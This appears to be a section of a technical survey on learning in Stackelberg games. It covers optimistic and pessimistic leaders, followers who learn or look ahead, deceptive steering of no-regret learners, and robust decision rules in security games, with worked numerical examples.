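### When plain estimates are enough

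Recent work shows that a leader, or a player in a related game, can sometimes do without pessimism. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) studies zero-sum games in which each player is penalized for moving away from a reference strategy, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty makes best responses smooth, much as entropy does for a quantal follower. Ordinary least squares is then enough, without subtracting anything for uncertainty, and the error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the size of the log. The log still has to cover deviations by either player.

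The small game with a noisy follower illustrates the faster rate. The leader's payoff is smooth and flat at its peak, so an error of 0.05 in γ reduces her payoff by 0.0025, and an error of 0.025 reduces it by 0.0006, about a quarter as much. Errors in γ shrink as 1/√n, so her loss shrinks as 1/n. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* extends the approach to games that are not zero-sum, but both papers study equilibria in games without a leader.

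Contracts are closer to a Stackelberg game, because a principal leads by offering an agent a share of the revenue and the agent then decides how hard to work. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (Høgsgaard, 2026) studies a principal who has a sample of agents from an unknown population and picks the share that would have earned the most from them. With on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² samples, this share's expected earnings are within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The result improves on earlier bounds and matches a known lower bound up to constants. The sample average is also within ε of the true expected earnings for every share at once, so the principal doesn't need to avoid any share for being poorly tested.

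Each agent's effort can still jump as the share changes, but this does no harm because each sample is an agent's full type, from which the principal can work out how that agent would respond to any share. Balcan and colleagues also consider a leader who learns from a sample of follower types, together with conditions that predict them, and then plays against new draws. A log of past rounds gives much less information because it contains only the response to the commitment the leader made. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025) cites an earlier proof that a principal who sees only the outcomes of her own offers may need exponentially many rounds, even with a single agent whose type never changes.

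## When the follower is learning too

Most of the followers so far have known what each action is worth to them. A retailer with a new product doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price, so he has to learn this while the supplier is learning too. His response depends on how he treats his own uncertainty, and the supplier, as leader, has to predict that as well.

### An optimistic follower

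The follower of Liu and colleagues is optimistic about a confidence ball of his own. With a ball of radius r_B around his estimate, he values each action at

θ̂_B · φ(x, b) + r_B ‖φ(x, b)‖\*,

which is its estimated payoff plus a bonus that is larger for actions he has tried less.

This rule assumes that the follower is uncertain about his payoffs, optimistic, and concerned only with the current round. To predict his response, the leader needs to know his estimate and his confidence radius, not just his true preferences. She can work these out if both players learn from the same record of actions and payoffs.

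The follower's optimism can raise or lower what the leader can earn. Suppose that in the small game with known payoffs the follower's estimates happen to be correct, but he has tried Left much more often than Right, so his bonus is 0.05 for Left and 0.3 for Right. If the leader plays Top with probability p, he values Left at p + 0.05 and Right at 1.3 − p. He plays Right up to p = 0.625, where she earns 3.625, more than the 3.5 she could get from a follower who knew his payoffs. If the bonuses were swapped, he would play Right only up to p = 0.375, and she could earn at most 3.375. A leader who expected a true best response would commit to p = 1/2 in both cases, earning 3.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second.

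The effect is temporary, because each time the follower plays Right, the bonus for Right shrinks and the threshold moves back towards 1/2. But it complicates measuring regret. Liu and colleagues define regret as if the follower always played his true best response. At p = 0.625, the leader's payoff under that definition is 1.625, a loss of 1.875 relative to the benchmark, although she actually earned 0.125 more than the benchmark.

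### The newsvendor pricing game

In each round of Liu and Rong's pricing game, the supplier sets a wholesale price a. The retailer then sets a retail price p, orders b units and pays the supplier ab. Demand is θ₀ − θ₁p plus random noise, and expected demand can't fall below zero. The retailer earns p for each unit he sells, and unsold units are worthless. The supplier has no production costs, and both players see the full demand after each round.

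A retailer who knew the demand distribution would order until one more unit was no longer worth its cost a. An extra unit brings in p only if demand exceeds the order, so he stops when the probability that demand stays below his order reaches (p − a)/p, called the critical fractile.

His price is harder to find. If he could never order too much or too little, he would maximise (p − a)(θ₀ − θ₁p), which gives

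p = (θ₀/θ₁ + a)/2.

This is the riskless price, and θ₀/θ₁ is the price at which expected demand reaches zero. With inventory risk the best price is a little lower, but no formula gives it directly, so the retailer in Liu and Rong's model uses the riskless price. They prove that when demand is known, the retailer has a unique best response to each wholesale price, the retailer's order falls as the wholesale price rises, and the game has a unique equilibrium.

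Their learning algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Both players estimate θ₀ and θ₁ from past prices and demands, and compute a confidence ball.
2. The supplier chooses the wholesale price and the parameters in the ball that together give her the highest income, expecting the retailer to respond optimistically.
3. The retailer finds the highest ratio θ₀/θ₁ in the ball and charges the riskless price for it.
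4. He orders the quantity at the critical fractile, using the same optimistic parameters.
5. He pays the supplier and sells what he can, and both players add the new demand figure to their data.

One of their experiments uses an intercept of 18 and a slope of 7, so the true ratio is 2.57. Suppose the ball is a circle of radius 0.5 around those values. The extreme ratios are the slopes of the two lines through the origin that just touch the circle:

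[θ₀θ₁ ± r√(θ₀² + θ₁² − r²)] / (θ₁² − r²) = (126 ± 9.65)/48.75,

which gives 2.39 and 2.78. At a wholesale price of 1, the retail price is 1.69 for the lowest ratio, 1.79 for the true one and 1.89 for the highest. The optimistic retailer charges 1.89.

To see who gains from his optimism, suppose also that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The next table compares three retailers who all face a wholesale price of 1.

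| Retailer | Retail price | Order, and supplier's income | His expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows demand, sets the best price | 1.75 | 5.57 | 3.63 |
| Knows demand, sets the riskless price | 1.79 | 5.35 | 3.62 |
| Optimistic, with a ball of radius 0.5 | 1.89 | 5.75 | 3.09 |

The optimist charges too much and orders too many units. At his price, expected demand is only 4.76. He loses 0.53 compared with the best he could do, while the supplier sells more than she would to either informed retailer.

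### What the two players lose while learning

Liu and Rong prove that the supplier's regret is at most of order √(T log T). Their bound on the retailer's regret is a constant plus ε_B T, minus a term of order log² T. The ε_B T term arises because the retailer sets the riskless price instead of the best one, however well he learns the demand, so he loses something in every round.

In the example, that permanent loss from riskless pricing is small, at 0.0085 a round, or 8.5 over a thousand rounds. The bound is much looser, because in the proof ε_B is the whole difference between his profit without inventory risk and his actual profit. At a wholesale price of 1 that difference is 0.70, about 80 times his real loss. The subtracted term is also misleading, because in the table uncertainty about demand adds to his loss. The term comes from a step that replaces the profit at the price he charges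 with the profit at the riskless price under known demand.

The supplier's guarantee depends on her knowing which rule the retailer uses. Liu and Rong show that if he used a different approximation, her regret would gain a term proportional to T, because she would be learning the best wholesale price for a different retailer. Here the loss would be small, about 0.015 a round. A supplier who expects riskless pricing ends up charging about 1.10, when she should charge about 1.16 if the retailer prices exactly.

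Liu and Rong compare their algorithm with UCB, which learns about each price separately. Their algorithm had lower regret over 20,000 trials in every setting they tried. But the comparison favours their algorithm, because UCB doesn't use the fact that demand is linear. Their settings list 50 prices between 0 and 50. If those are evenly spaced wholesale prices, then with a demand intercept of 18 and slope of 7, all but about three are too high for the retailer to make a profit, and UCB has to try each one to learn this.

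Both regret bounds also rely on a claim that the ball shrinks in every direction, with the error in θ falling as √(log t / t) after t rounds. This requires the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix V to grow in proportion to t. Liu and Rong assume this growth, along with sufficient exploration, but don't prove that their algorithm produces it.

The estimation error may not fall as fast as claimed, because only variation in the retail price can separate the slope of demand from its intercept. If t rounds have prices with mean m and variance s², the smallest eigenvalue is roughly ts²/(1 + m²), so the price has to keep varying, but it settles down if the algorithm works. Suppose its distance from the final price shrinks as √(log t / t), as the lemma implies. The squared distances add up to only about log² t, and the error in the least-tested direction falls roughly as 1/√(log t), far slower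 than claimed. At a settled price of 1.79, a demand line with intercept 14.43 and slope 5 predicts the same sales as the true one, 5.5 units, although its ratio of intercept to slope is 2.89. The regret may still be sublinear, but showing this needs a different proof.

### Steering a follower who learns from averages

The supplier gained from the retailer's optimism without trying to. Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, study a leader who sets out to exploit a learning follower. Their follower uses UCB. In round t he picks the action with the highest value of

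average payoff so far + c√(ln t / N),

where N is the number of times he has tried the action and c sets how much he explores. He sees only his own action and payoff and never the leader's commitment, so he keeps one average per action whatever she was doing at the time.

The leader first gives one of the follower's actions, which Kocabay and colleagues call the honeypot, a high payoff for him. Then she switches to a commitment under which that action is good for her and bad for him. He keeps choosing it until its average payoff has fallen far enough. She beats the strong Stackelberg value if her total gain during those rounds exceeds what she gave up during the setup. In a game of T rounds, if he keeps choosing the honeypot for a fixed share of the game and the setup takes only about √(T ln T) rounds, her gain grows in proportion to T.

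Their test game shows how this works.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 1, 0.45 | 0, 0.55 |

The leader wants to play Row 2 and have the follower choose the first column, but the follower prefers the second column against Row 2. Her best ordinary commitment is to play Row 1 with probability 1/11, which is just enough to make him indifferent between the columns. If he breaks the tie in her favour, she earns 10/11 a round.

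Suppose c is 0.1. The leader plays Row 1 for the first two rounds, while the follower tries each column once and receives 1 and 0. Then she plays Row 2 for good. He never goes back to the second column, because the first column's average never falls below 0.45 and the second column's value is only 0.35 even after 200,000 rounds. She earns 199,998, compared with 181,818 from the ordinary equilibrium. He loses about 0.1 a round without discovering it. He gets stuck because he explores too little. With c = √2, the value in the original UCB rule, the exploration bonus for an action he had tried once would exceed 1 from the second round on, and he would soon try the second column again.

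The experiments give weaker support than the theorem does. Kocabay and colleagues set c to 0.2 in this game and use a honeypot of 1,000 rounds. The follower stays in the trap for about 3,500 rounds, too few for the leader to recover what she lost in setting it up. Over 200,000 rounds the deceptive leader earns 150,188, because she returns to the equilibrium commitment once he escapes. The comparison leader earns 95,009, but she holds the follower at exact indifference, so he splits his choices between the columns. Both totals are below 181,818. A leader who played Row 1 with probability 0.12 would make the follower prefer the first column by 0.032. He would try the second only about 450 times, and she would earn about 175,600 without any deception. In randomly generated ten-by-ten games, the deceptive leader earns 2,107 over 20,000 rounds and the comparison leader earns 9,897.

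Deception also requires a lot of information. The leader must know both players' payoffs, and the main theorem assumes she also sees how often the follower has tried each action and the average payoff he has recorded for it. If she sees only his actions, she can still count them but must estimate the averages from what she knows of his payoffs. She then has to keep up the honeypot until the lowest plausible value of the target action exceeds the highest plausible value of every other action, which makes the setup longer. The follower can defend himself by watching for sudden drops in his payoffs. In the test game, a follower who did this escaped after three rounds, and the leader finished 527 behind the comparison leader.

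Using a rule designed for changing payoffs doesn't always protect the follower either. Many such rules are "no-regret", meaning that on average he does almost as well as he would have with the best single action in hindsight. Against some of them, including the widely used multiplicative weights rule, a leader can beat the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to T. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the leader's best sequence of actions, even if the leader knows the follower's rule exactly and can mix.

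A stronger property, no swap regret, does protect him. A follower has no swap regret if, on average, he couldn't have gained by replacing one of his actions with another every time he played it. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a leader facing such a follower can't do better than the Stackelberg value in the long run if the game is finite and both players know the payoffs. Her payoff can take a very long time to fall to that value.

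A learning follower can also reduce the leader's payoff. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) gives a game in which the leader earns 3/2 a round at the equilibrium, where the follower is indifferent. To make him strictly prefer the action she wants, she has to move away from the equilibrium. The closer she stays, the less he loses from each mistake, and the more mistakes he can make while remaining a no-regret learner. If the game lasts 10,000 rounds and his total regret may reach 100, she can lose about 2,350 of the 15,000 she would earn in equilibrium, even with the best margin, about 0.04. In general, her loss over T rounds can be of order √(T f), where f is the regret he may accumulate.

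### Followers who look ahead

All these followers choose the action that looks best to them now. A follower who cares about later rounds may choose a worse action now to change what the leader believes. Such a follower can easily exploit the bisecting leader from the repeated game, who uses five tests to narrow down γ from a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose γ is really 1.2. If he honestly plays Right in all five tests, she settles on γ = 1.1875, and he then earns 0.549 a round. If he plays Left in all five, she concludes that γ is near 0.8 and plays Top less often, and he earns 0.667 a round. Each lie lowers his payoff by about 0.1, and he makes up the total loss within five more rounds. Over a thousand rounds he gains 117 by lying, and her regret rises from 2.7 to 111.

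The retailer in Liu and Rong's model has less scope to mislead the supplier, because she sets her price from demand figures that he can't fake. Liu and Rong assume that he doesn't try to mislead her.

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a follower who knows the leader's payoffs and her learning algorithm. He discounts the future, valuing a payoff n rounds from now at gⁿ times the same payoff today, for some g below 1. To limit his incentive to lie through his responses, the leader waits D rounds before she uses any of them. If his payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a lie can then gain him at most g^D/(1 − g), so he won't give up more than that to tell one. To keep his sacrifice below ε, she can set D to (1/(1 − g)) × ln(1/((1 − g)ε)), rounded up. With ε = 0.01, that is 70 rounds for g = 0.9 and 922 for g = 0.99.

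With the delay, a strategic follower's responses are always within ε of his best. The leader then needs a learning method that tolerates these errors, and the method depends on the game.

A seller who faces a returning buyer with a fixed but unknown value shows how a leader can allow for them. Haghtalab and colleagues have her proceed as follows:

1. She posts a test price in the middle of the range where his value could lie.
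2. If he buys, she raises the bottom of the range to a quarter of its width below the test price. If he refuses, she lowers the top to a quarter of its width above it. Each test therefore leaves three quarters of the range instead of half, and a small lie can't push his true value outside it.
3. While she waits out the delay, she posts a price below the bottom of the range she had before the test, which he accepts.

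Her total regret is of order log T + H log H, where H = 1/(1 − g) measures how far ahead he looks. The waiting price is a pessimistic commitment because it is safe for every value he could still have, and she takes risks only in the test rounds.

The same delay helps in the game with γ. If g is 0.9 and the leader waits 70 rounds after each test, committing to the bottom of her range in the meantime, her regret over a thousand rounds is about 15 if the follower answers honestly. He might still lie in the last test, where honesty gains him only 0.006, and that would add about 4 to her regret. Without the delay, even a follower who discounts at this rate gains from telling the five lies.

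In security games, an attacker who looks ahead may attack a target that isn't quite his best. The attack still shows that the target needs nearly as much protection as it had, or more. Haghtalab and colleagues use this in their algorithm, Clinch, which keeps a lower limit on the protection each target needs and raises that limit when the target is attacked. With n targets, Clinch needs about n tests, up to logarithmic factors, while the best earlier method needed about n³ to find an exact optimum.

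The simplest way to use a delay of D rounds is to run D copies of a learning algorithm in turn, which can multiply regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this increase by grouping tests into batches, so that in several games the delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. If the leader doesn't know the follower's discount factor g, she can run copies with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on and combine what they find. In security games this multiplies the part of her regret due to the follower's patience by about log T. The required delay grows without limit as g approaches 1, so the method gives no protection against a follower who values later rounds as much as the current one.

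## Which value should guide a commitment

A leader can score each commitment by its worst case, its best case or something in between. If the best commitment depends on which score she uses, she needs a reason to trust one score over the others.

### The argument for the guarantee

The case for max-min rests on four premises:

1. The leader can't take a commitment back once the follower has responded to it.
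2. Any parameter in the ball may be the true one.
3. She has no probabilities to attach to those parameters.
4. Without probabilities, she should compare commitments by the payoffs they guarantee.

If all four conditions hold, the leader should choose the max-min commitment. As Kroer and colleagues note, if the follower's payoffs are not the worst ones in the set, she can earn more than her guarantee but not less.

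The first premise rules out trying a commitment and correcting it later, which is the main argument for optimism, but it doesn't show that only the worst case matters. Even if a supplier can't undo any of the fifty contracts she signs in fifty unrelated towns, gains in some will offset losses in others, so she has good reason to care about the average.

The true payoffs lie in the leader's uncertainty ball only with the probability she chose when she built it, and her payoff can drop sharply if they fall even slightly outside. In the two-by-two game where the follower's payoff γ is assumed to lie between 0.8 and 1.2, the max-min leader plays Top with probability 4/9. The follower then avoids Left for every γ in that range but plays Left for any lower γ. If γ is 0.79, she earns 1.444 instead of the 3.444 she thought was guaranteed.

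The confidence level therefore matters, and the max-min rule does not determine it. Suppose the range is a 95 per cent interval from a Gaussian estimate of 1. With an 80 per cent interval, the max-min leader would have put 0.465 on Top, and with a 99.9 per cent interval, 0.399. A leader who treated the Gaussian as her beliefs and maximised her expected payoff would stop at the lower end of an interval of about 99 per cent, because crossing the edge lowers her payoff by 2. If crossing lowered it by only 0.2, she would stop at the lower end of an interval of about 84 per cent. The right level depends on the stakes, which the usual formulas for a confidence ball do not include.

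Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) met the same difficulty in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*. They built each interval by extending a multiple of the standard deviation on either side of the mean. They tried eight multipliers from 0.6 to 2 and found that the choice could change the results significantly. The best multiplier was smaller in games with few targets and in games with more uncertainty. They report no obvious way to set it except by experiment.

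The third premise is often too strong. Parameters near the centre of the ball fit the data better than those near its edge, and max-min ignores this difference.

Most of the dispute is over the fourth premise. Suppose one commitment yields 0.5 for certain and another yields between 0.499 and 10. A max-min leader chooses the first, giving up a possible gain of 9.5 to avoid a possible loss of 0.001. Each commitment does have a guaranteed payoff, but it doesn't follow that the leader should ignore everything else about the commitment.

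### Optimism as a way of choosing what to try

The case for max-max assumes that the leader will commit again and that acting on an overestimate corrects it, as in the regret argument. She can then use the best case to choose which commitment to try next, without believing she will achieve it. In the small game after 123 rounds, the max-max value was 9.72, although none of her payoffs in the table exceeds 4. She should not expect to receive 9.72, but the value did direct her to the outcome she knew least about.

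A leader who cares only about her average payoff can also have reason to try an uncertain commitment. Suppose one commitment is known to yield 0.5 and another yields a fixed amount between 0.25 and 0.65, with every amount equally likely. A single trial would reveal that amount. The second commitment's expected payoff is 0.45, so trying it lowers her expected payoff by 0.05 in that round. She can then keep whichever commitment is better, which raises her expected payoff by 0.028 in each later round. The trial increases her expected total payoff if at least two rounds remain after it.

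The argument fails when no rounds remain, and it is weak at an edge, as the repeated game with γ showed.

A defender can be optimistic when choosing what to ask about uncertain payoffs and still commit cautiously. In *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014), she pays experts to narrow her intervals for an attacker's payoffs. With each question, she asks whether the attacker's reward and penalty at one target lie above the middle of their intervals. In one method, she chooses the question that would help her most, assuming the answer will rule out the payoffs that currently hurt her most. With 20 targets, this optimistic method reduced her possible loss significantly faster than random questions or a pessimistic version did.

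### Minimax regret

Nguyen and colleagues object that max-min ignores how much the leader's choice matters. In some cases she does badly whatever she commits to, and guarding against those cases gains her little. They prefer minimax regret, a rule they trace to the statistician Leonard Savage. For each parameter, she compares her payoff with what the best commitment for that parameter would have earned. She then chooses the commitment whose largest shortfall is smallest:

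minimise over x [ maximum over θ of ( maximum over x′ of u_L(x′, θ) − u_L(x, θ) ) ].

Here u_L(x, θ) is the leader's payoff when the follower responds to x under θ. This regret covers one commitment and every possible parameter, unlike the Stackelberg regret of earlier sections, which is computed for the true parameter and summed over rounds.

Their example has three targets and one guard. The defender's payoffs, if the attacker strikes the target, are as follows.

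| Target | Payoff if guarded | Payoff if unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 |

The defender knows only that each target is worth between 0 and 10 to the attacker if unguarded and between −4 and 0 if guarded. The max-min defender always guards target 1 because an attack there would hurt her most, even though guarding it improves her payoff by only 1. If the attacker then strikes target 2, she gets −6 instead of the 5 she would have had by guarding it, a regret of 11. The minimax-regret defender guards targets 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22. Her worst expected payoff falls slightly, from −6 to −6.66, but her expected payoff from an attack on target 2 rises from −6 to −1.16.

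Nguyen and colleagues give the largest regret of this mixed plan as 6.2, which looks too low. Suppose the attacker gains 2.1 from target 1 if it is unguarded and loses 4 if it is guarded, and gains 0.02 from target 2 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. Against the mixed plan he strikes target 1, and the defender gets −6.66. If she had guarded target 1 with probability 0.35 and target 2 with probability 0.65, he would have struck target 2 and she would have got 1.15. Her regret is 7.81, still well below 11.

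If the leader minimizes her largest regret, adding a commitment that she doesn't choose can change her choice, which can't happen if she maximizes her guarantee. Suppose she must choose a pure commitment, and A gives her 0.5 in either of two cases, while B gives her 0.35 in the first and 0.75 in the second. Her largest regret is 0.25 with A and 0.15 with B, so she picks B. Now add C, which gives her 0.8 in the first case and nothing in the second. She could now have had 0.8 in the first case, so the largest regrets become 0.3 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.75 for C, and she switches from B to A.

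### Weights on the best case and on each parameter

A leader can also mix the two extreme values. The Hurwicz rule scores a commitment by

α × best case + (1 − α) × worst case,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures her optimism. Collina, Derr and Roth (2024), in *Commitments with Ambiguity*, set this score beside the pessimistic and optimistic ones for a leader who commits to a set of strategies without revealing which she will use. The formula works equally well for a ball of parameters. But it uses only two points of the ball, and the leader has to find α somewhere.

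A leader with a prior over the uncertain parameters can maximise her expected payoff. This answers the complaint that max-min treats all parameters alike, but it needs the probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues say that in counter-terrorism, the main use of security games, a prior can be nearly as hard to assess as the payoffs. *A Unifying Methodology for Confronting Uncertainties in Security Games*, a doctoral summary by Nguyen, bases the choice between robust and probabilistic methods on how much data the defender has.

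A leader can also use a set of priors, which is a middle ground between relying on one prior and using none. A distributionally robust leader chooses the commitment whose lowest expected payoff across the priors in the set is highest. Sinha cites a 2022 paper by Ananthanarayanan and Kroer that applies this idea to a leader who is unsure of the follower's utility model.

Sinha's own leader uses a convex risk measure, which penalises distributions according to how far they stray from a reference distribution. If X is the leader's random payoff, she values it at

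minimum over q of [ expected value of X under q + penalty(q) ].

Several of the other rules are special cases of this measure. If one distribution has zero penalty and all others have an infinite penalty, the measure is an ordinary expected payoff. If every distribution over the ball has zero penalty, it is the worst case. The distributionally robust leader gives some distributions zero penalty and the rest an infinite penalty. In Sinha's main example, entropic utility, the penalty is 1/θ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference distribution, so a larger θ means more aversion to risk. Here θ is a single number, not a payoff parameter. Sinha applies the measure to chance events that neither player can foresee, such as where animals will be, and distinguishes these from payoffs that the leader hasn't learned. The leader can apply the same formula to her beliefs about an unknown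 payoff.

### Why the rules agree at an edge

In the game with γ between 0.8 and 1.2, most of these leaders make the same commitment. The next table compares that game with a choice in which only the leader's own payoff is uncertain. There, one commitment gives her 0.5 for certain, the other gives her between 0.35 and 0.75, and she may mix them.

| Rule | Probability of Top when γ is uncertain | Probability of the uncertain commitment when only her payoff is |
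|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 4/9 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 4/9 | 5/8 |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 4/9 | 1 |
| Expected payoff, uniform prior | 4/9 | 1 |
| Max-max | 6/11 | 1 |

The agreement in the middle column comes from the size of the drop. If the leader raises the probability of Top from 4/9 to 6/11, she gains 0.101 if the follower still plays Right and loses 1.899 if he switches to Left. The move is worth making only if the odds that he still plays Right are at least about 19 to 1.

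A leader who minimises regret stays at 4/9, where her regret is at most 0.101, reached when γ is 1.2. Any commitment a little higher exposes her to a regret of almost 2. A leader with a uniform prior also stays at 4/9, because adding 0.01 to the probability of Top gains her 0.01 but raises the chance of Left by about 8 percentage points, which lowers her expected payoff by 0.16. A Hurwicz leader moves to 6/11 if her weight on the best case exceeds 0.95, and otherwise stays at 4/9.

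More data strengthens the agreement. If the range narrows to between 0.98 and 1.02, the possible gain falls to 0.01 while the possible loss stays near 2, so the Hurwicz leader needs a weight above 0.995.

A prior can still break the agreement if it puts little probability on the bottom of the range. Suppose the leader thinks γ is 0.8 with probability 3 per cent and 1.2 otherwise. Her expected payoff at 6/11 is 3.485, so she switches to it from 4/9. If she is distributionally robust and allows that the 3 per cent might be 6, her lowest expected payoff at 6/11 is 3.425 and she returns to 4/9. With entropic utility, she returns once θ exceeds about 0.5. Her choice depends on whether the probability that γ is 0.8 is above or below 5 per cent, which few defenders could estimate from experience. This is a practical argument for caution that doesn't depend on the fourth premise.

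When only the leader's own payoff is uncertain, the decision criteria can disagree. The uncertain commitment in the table can pay the leader 0.25 more or 0.15 less than the 0.5 she gets from the certain one. A max-min leader avoids it, a regret minimiser plays it with probability 5/8, and a leader with a uniform prior always plays it because its average payoff is 0.55. A Hurwicz leader chooses it if her weight on the best case exceeds 0.375. As the range narrows around 0.55, the possible gain and loss both shrink, and once the low end passes 0.5, every leader chooses the uncertain commitment.

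The leader's caution also affects the follower. *Robust Stackelberg game in communication systems*, by Parsaeefard, van der Schaar and Sharafat, studies radio users who share a channel and interfere with one another. When leaders guard against worst-case errors in their own information, their utilities fall and the followers' rise. When followers guard against bad measurements instead, the leaders gain, because cautious followers interfere with them less. A leader's pessimism also helps the follower in the earlier example of two firms, where a pessimistic leader makes 3.4 units instead of 3.5 and the follower's profit rises from 3.06 to 3.24.

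### Defending targets when payoffs lie in intervals

Security games provide the most direct tests of these rules. The attacker picks one target, and the defender spreads a limited number of guards among the targets. This structure makes max-min much easier to compute than in the hard games described earlier. Kiekintveld and colleagues fix a payoff that the defender would like to guarantee. For each target, they calculate the least protection that either leaves her with at least that payoff after an attack there or makes the attack implausible for any attacker whose payoffs lie in the intervals. If she has enough guards to provide this protection at every target, she can guarantee the payoff, and they try a higher one. Their method solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that an exact mixed-integer programme needed for 300 targets.

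They then measured how much payoff the defender gives up for the guarantee. In 200 random games, the defender lost between 10 and 20 from a successful attack, and the attacker gained an amount in the same range. The defender planned for intervals of increasing width around the attacker's payoffs. When the attacker's payoffs were exactly the original ones, she earned slightly less than a defender who knew them. But she had a high guarantee when the intervals were narrow, and she did better against an attacker who chose the target that hurt her most.

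A second test compared defenders by average payoff, which is what a Bayesian defender tries to maximize. Kiekintveld and colleagues drew 300 games from each of three classes and gave every unknown attacker payoff a known probability distribution. They compared the max-min defender with a Bayesian method that sampled thousands of attackers from those distributions, and with a defender who treated the average attacker payoffs as exact. With uniform distributions, the max-min defender had the highest average payoff. With Gaussian distributions, the Bayesian method did slightly better, mostly when uncertainty was large. The defender who treated the averages as exact did poorly in every class, as one would expect of a leader whose commitment leaves the attacker indifferent between targets.

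The comparison favors the interval method because the experimenters picked the best multiplier for each setting after seeing the results. It also favors the Bayesian method, which was given the true distributions that a real defender wouldn't know. On balance, it supports the conclusion from the two-by-two game that even a leader who cares about average payoff benefits from a safe margin, and that the exact rule for setting the margin matters less.

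The experiments on minimax regret show that a defender can compute the rule for games of moderate size. Nguyen and colleagues generated 120 games for each setting, with eight guards and attacker payoffs known to within an interval of width 2, an uncertainty of roughly 30 per cent. Their algorithm builds up a list of attackers, much as column-and-constraint generation builds up a list of parameters. Each round adds the attacker who would make the defender regret her current plan most. With 50 targets, the algorithm took about ten minutes and 15 rounds. With 20 targets, nine rounds brought the plan within 5 per cent of the smallest possible regret. Beyond the three-target example, Nguyen and colleagues don't compare what a regret minimiser and a max-min defender would earn.

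Later work applied the rule to wildlife protection. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), a survey, describes ARROW, an algorithm that minimises the largest regret when poachers' payoffs lie in intervals. ARROW measures regret under a model of how attackers behave and concentrates on zero-sum games, in which the poacher's gain is the defender's loss. These games lack the drop at the edge that leads the rules to agree, so the choice between max-min and regret should matter more.

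### Risk attitudes and elephants

Sinha tested risk-averse players on data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, where collars on four elephants recorded 1,592 locations between 2003 and 2007. An existing benchmark groups these locations into ten targets. Two patrols defend the targets against one poacher. In the benchmark, an elephant is worth $2,350 to the poacher, the approximate black-market price of two tusks, and $22,966 to the defender, the estimated ecotourism income from one elephant in a year. A patrol reduces both sides' stakes at a target to a fifth.

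The players choose without knowing where the elephants will be. A risk-averse poacher therefore spreads his attacks over more targets, and Sinha found that the defender's best reply was to concentrate patrols on the places elephants visited most. The defender's own risk aversion mainly changed how far she moved the patrols.

Sinha tested this by choosing patrols from the earliest 70 per cent of the locations and evaluating them on the remaining 30 per cent, letting the poacher choose again. Plans that allowed for risk attitudes did essentially no worse than a plan that ignored them. The gains were clearest when each patrol could cover only one target and the poacher was strongly risk-averse, with θ equal to 5. The gains stayed near zero when patrols could move between targets and two patrols together could cover up to seven.

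The locations are real, but the poacher is simulated, and four elephants are a small sample. The clearest gains also came from knowing the poacher's attitude to risk, which a real defender would have to estimate. The test modestly supports modelling risk attitudes, but it doesn't show how cautious a defender should be about payoffs she hasn't learned.

### Several followers and the worst equilibrium

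A leader who faces several followers can be uncertain about the outcome even when she knows every payoff, because the followers' game may have more than one equilibrium. Suppose she can fund a joint venture. Each of two followers earns 1 if both join, loses 1 if he joins alone and gets 0 if he stays out. The leader earns 10 if both join, loses 5 otherwise, and earns 2 if she doesn't fund the venture. Once she funds it, "both join" and "neither joins" are both equilibria. An optimistic leader expects to earn 10 and funds the venture, while a pessimistic leader expects to lose 5 and takes the 2 instead.

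Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, defend the pessimistic choice. The standard formulation lets the leader pick the equilibrium she likes best, but that equilibrium may be worse for all the followers than another one, and she can't make them play it. They accept favourable tie-breaking when there is only one follower, since he loses nothing by choosing the action she prefers. In the joint venture, however, neither follower is indifferent. If each expects the other to stay out, he strictly prefers to stay out too, even if the leader offers slightly more.

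They let the followers play any approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than ε by deviating, and find the best payoff the leader can secure against the worst of these. Her value is the limit of that payoff as ε goes to zero. They use approximate equilibria because the set of exact equilibria can change abruptly with a small change in the commitment and is sometimes empty. The limit can be strictly lower than the value calculated from exact equilibria. In the small game, which has a single follower, the robust value found earlier tends to 3.5 as the tolerance shrinks, so this form of caution does not lower her value. In their continuous-time model with several followers, Li, Zhang and Zhu turn the leader's problem into a zero-sum game, but their treatment of that game is partly heuristic.
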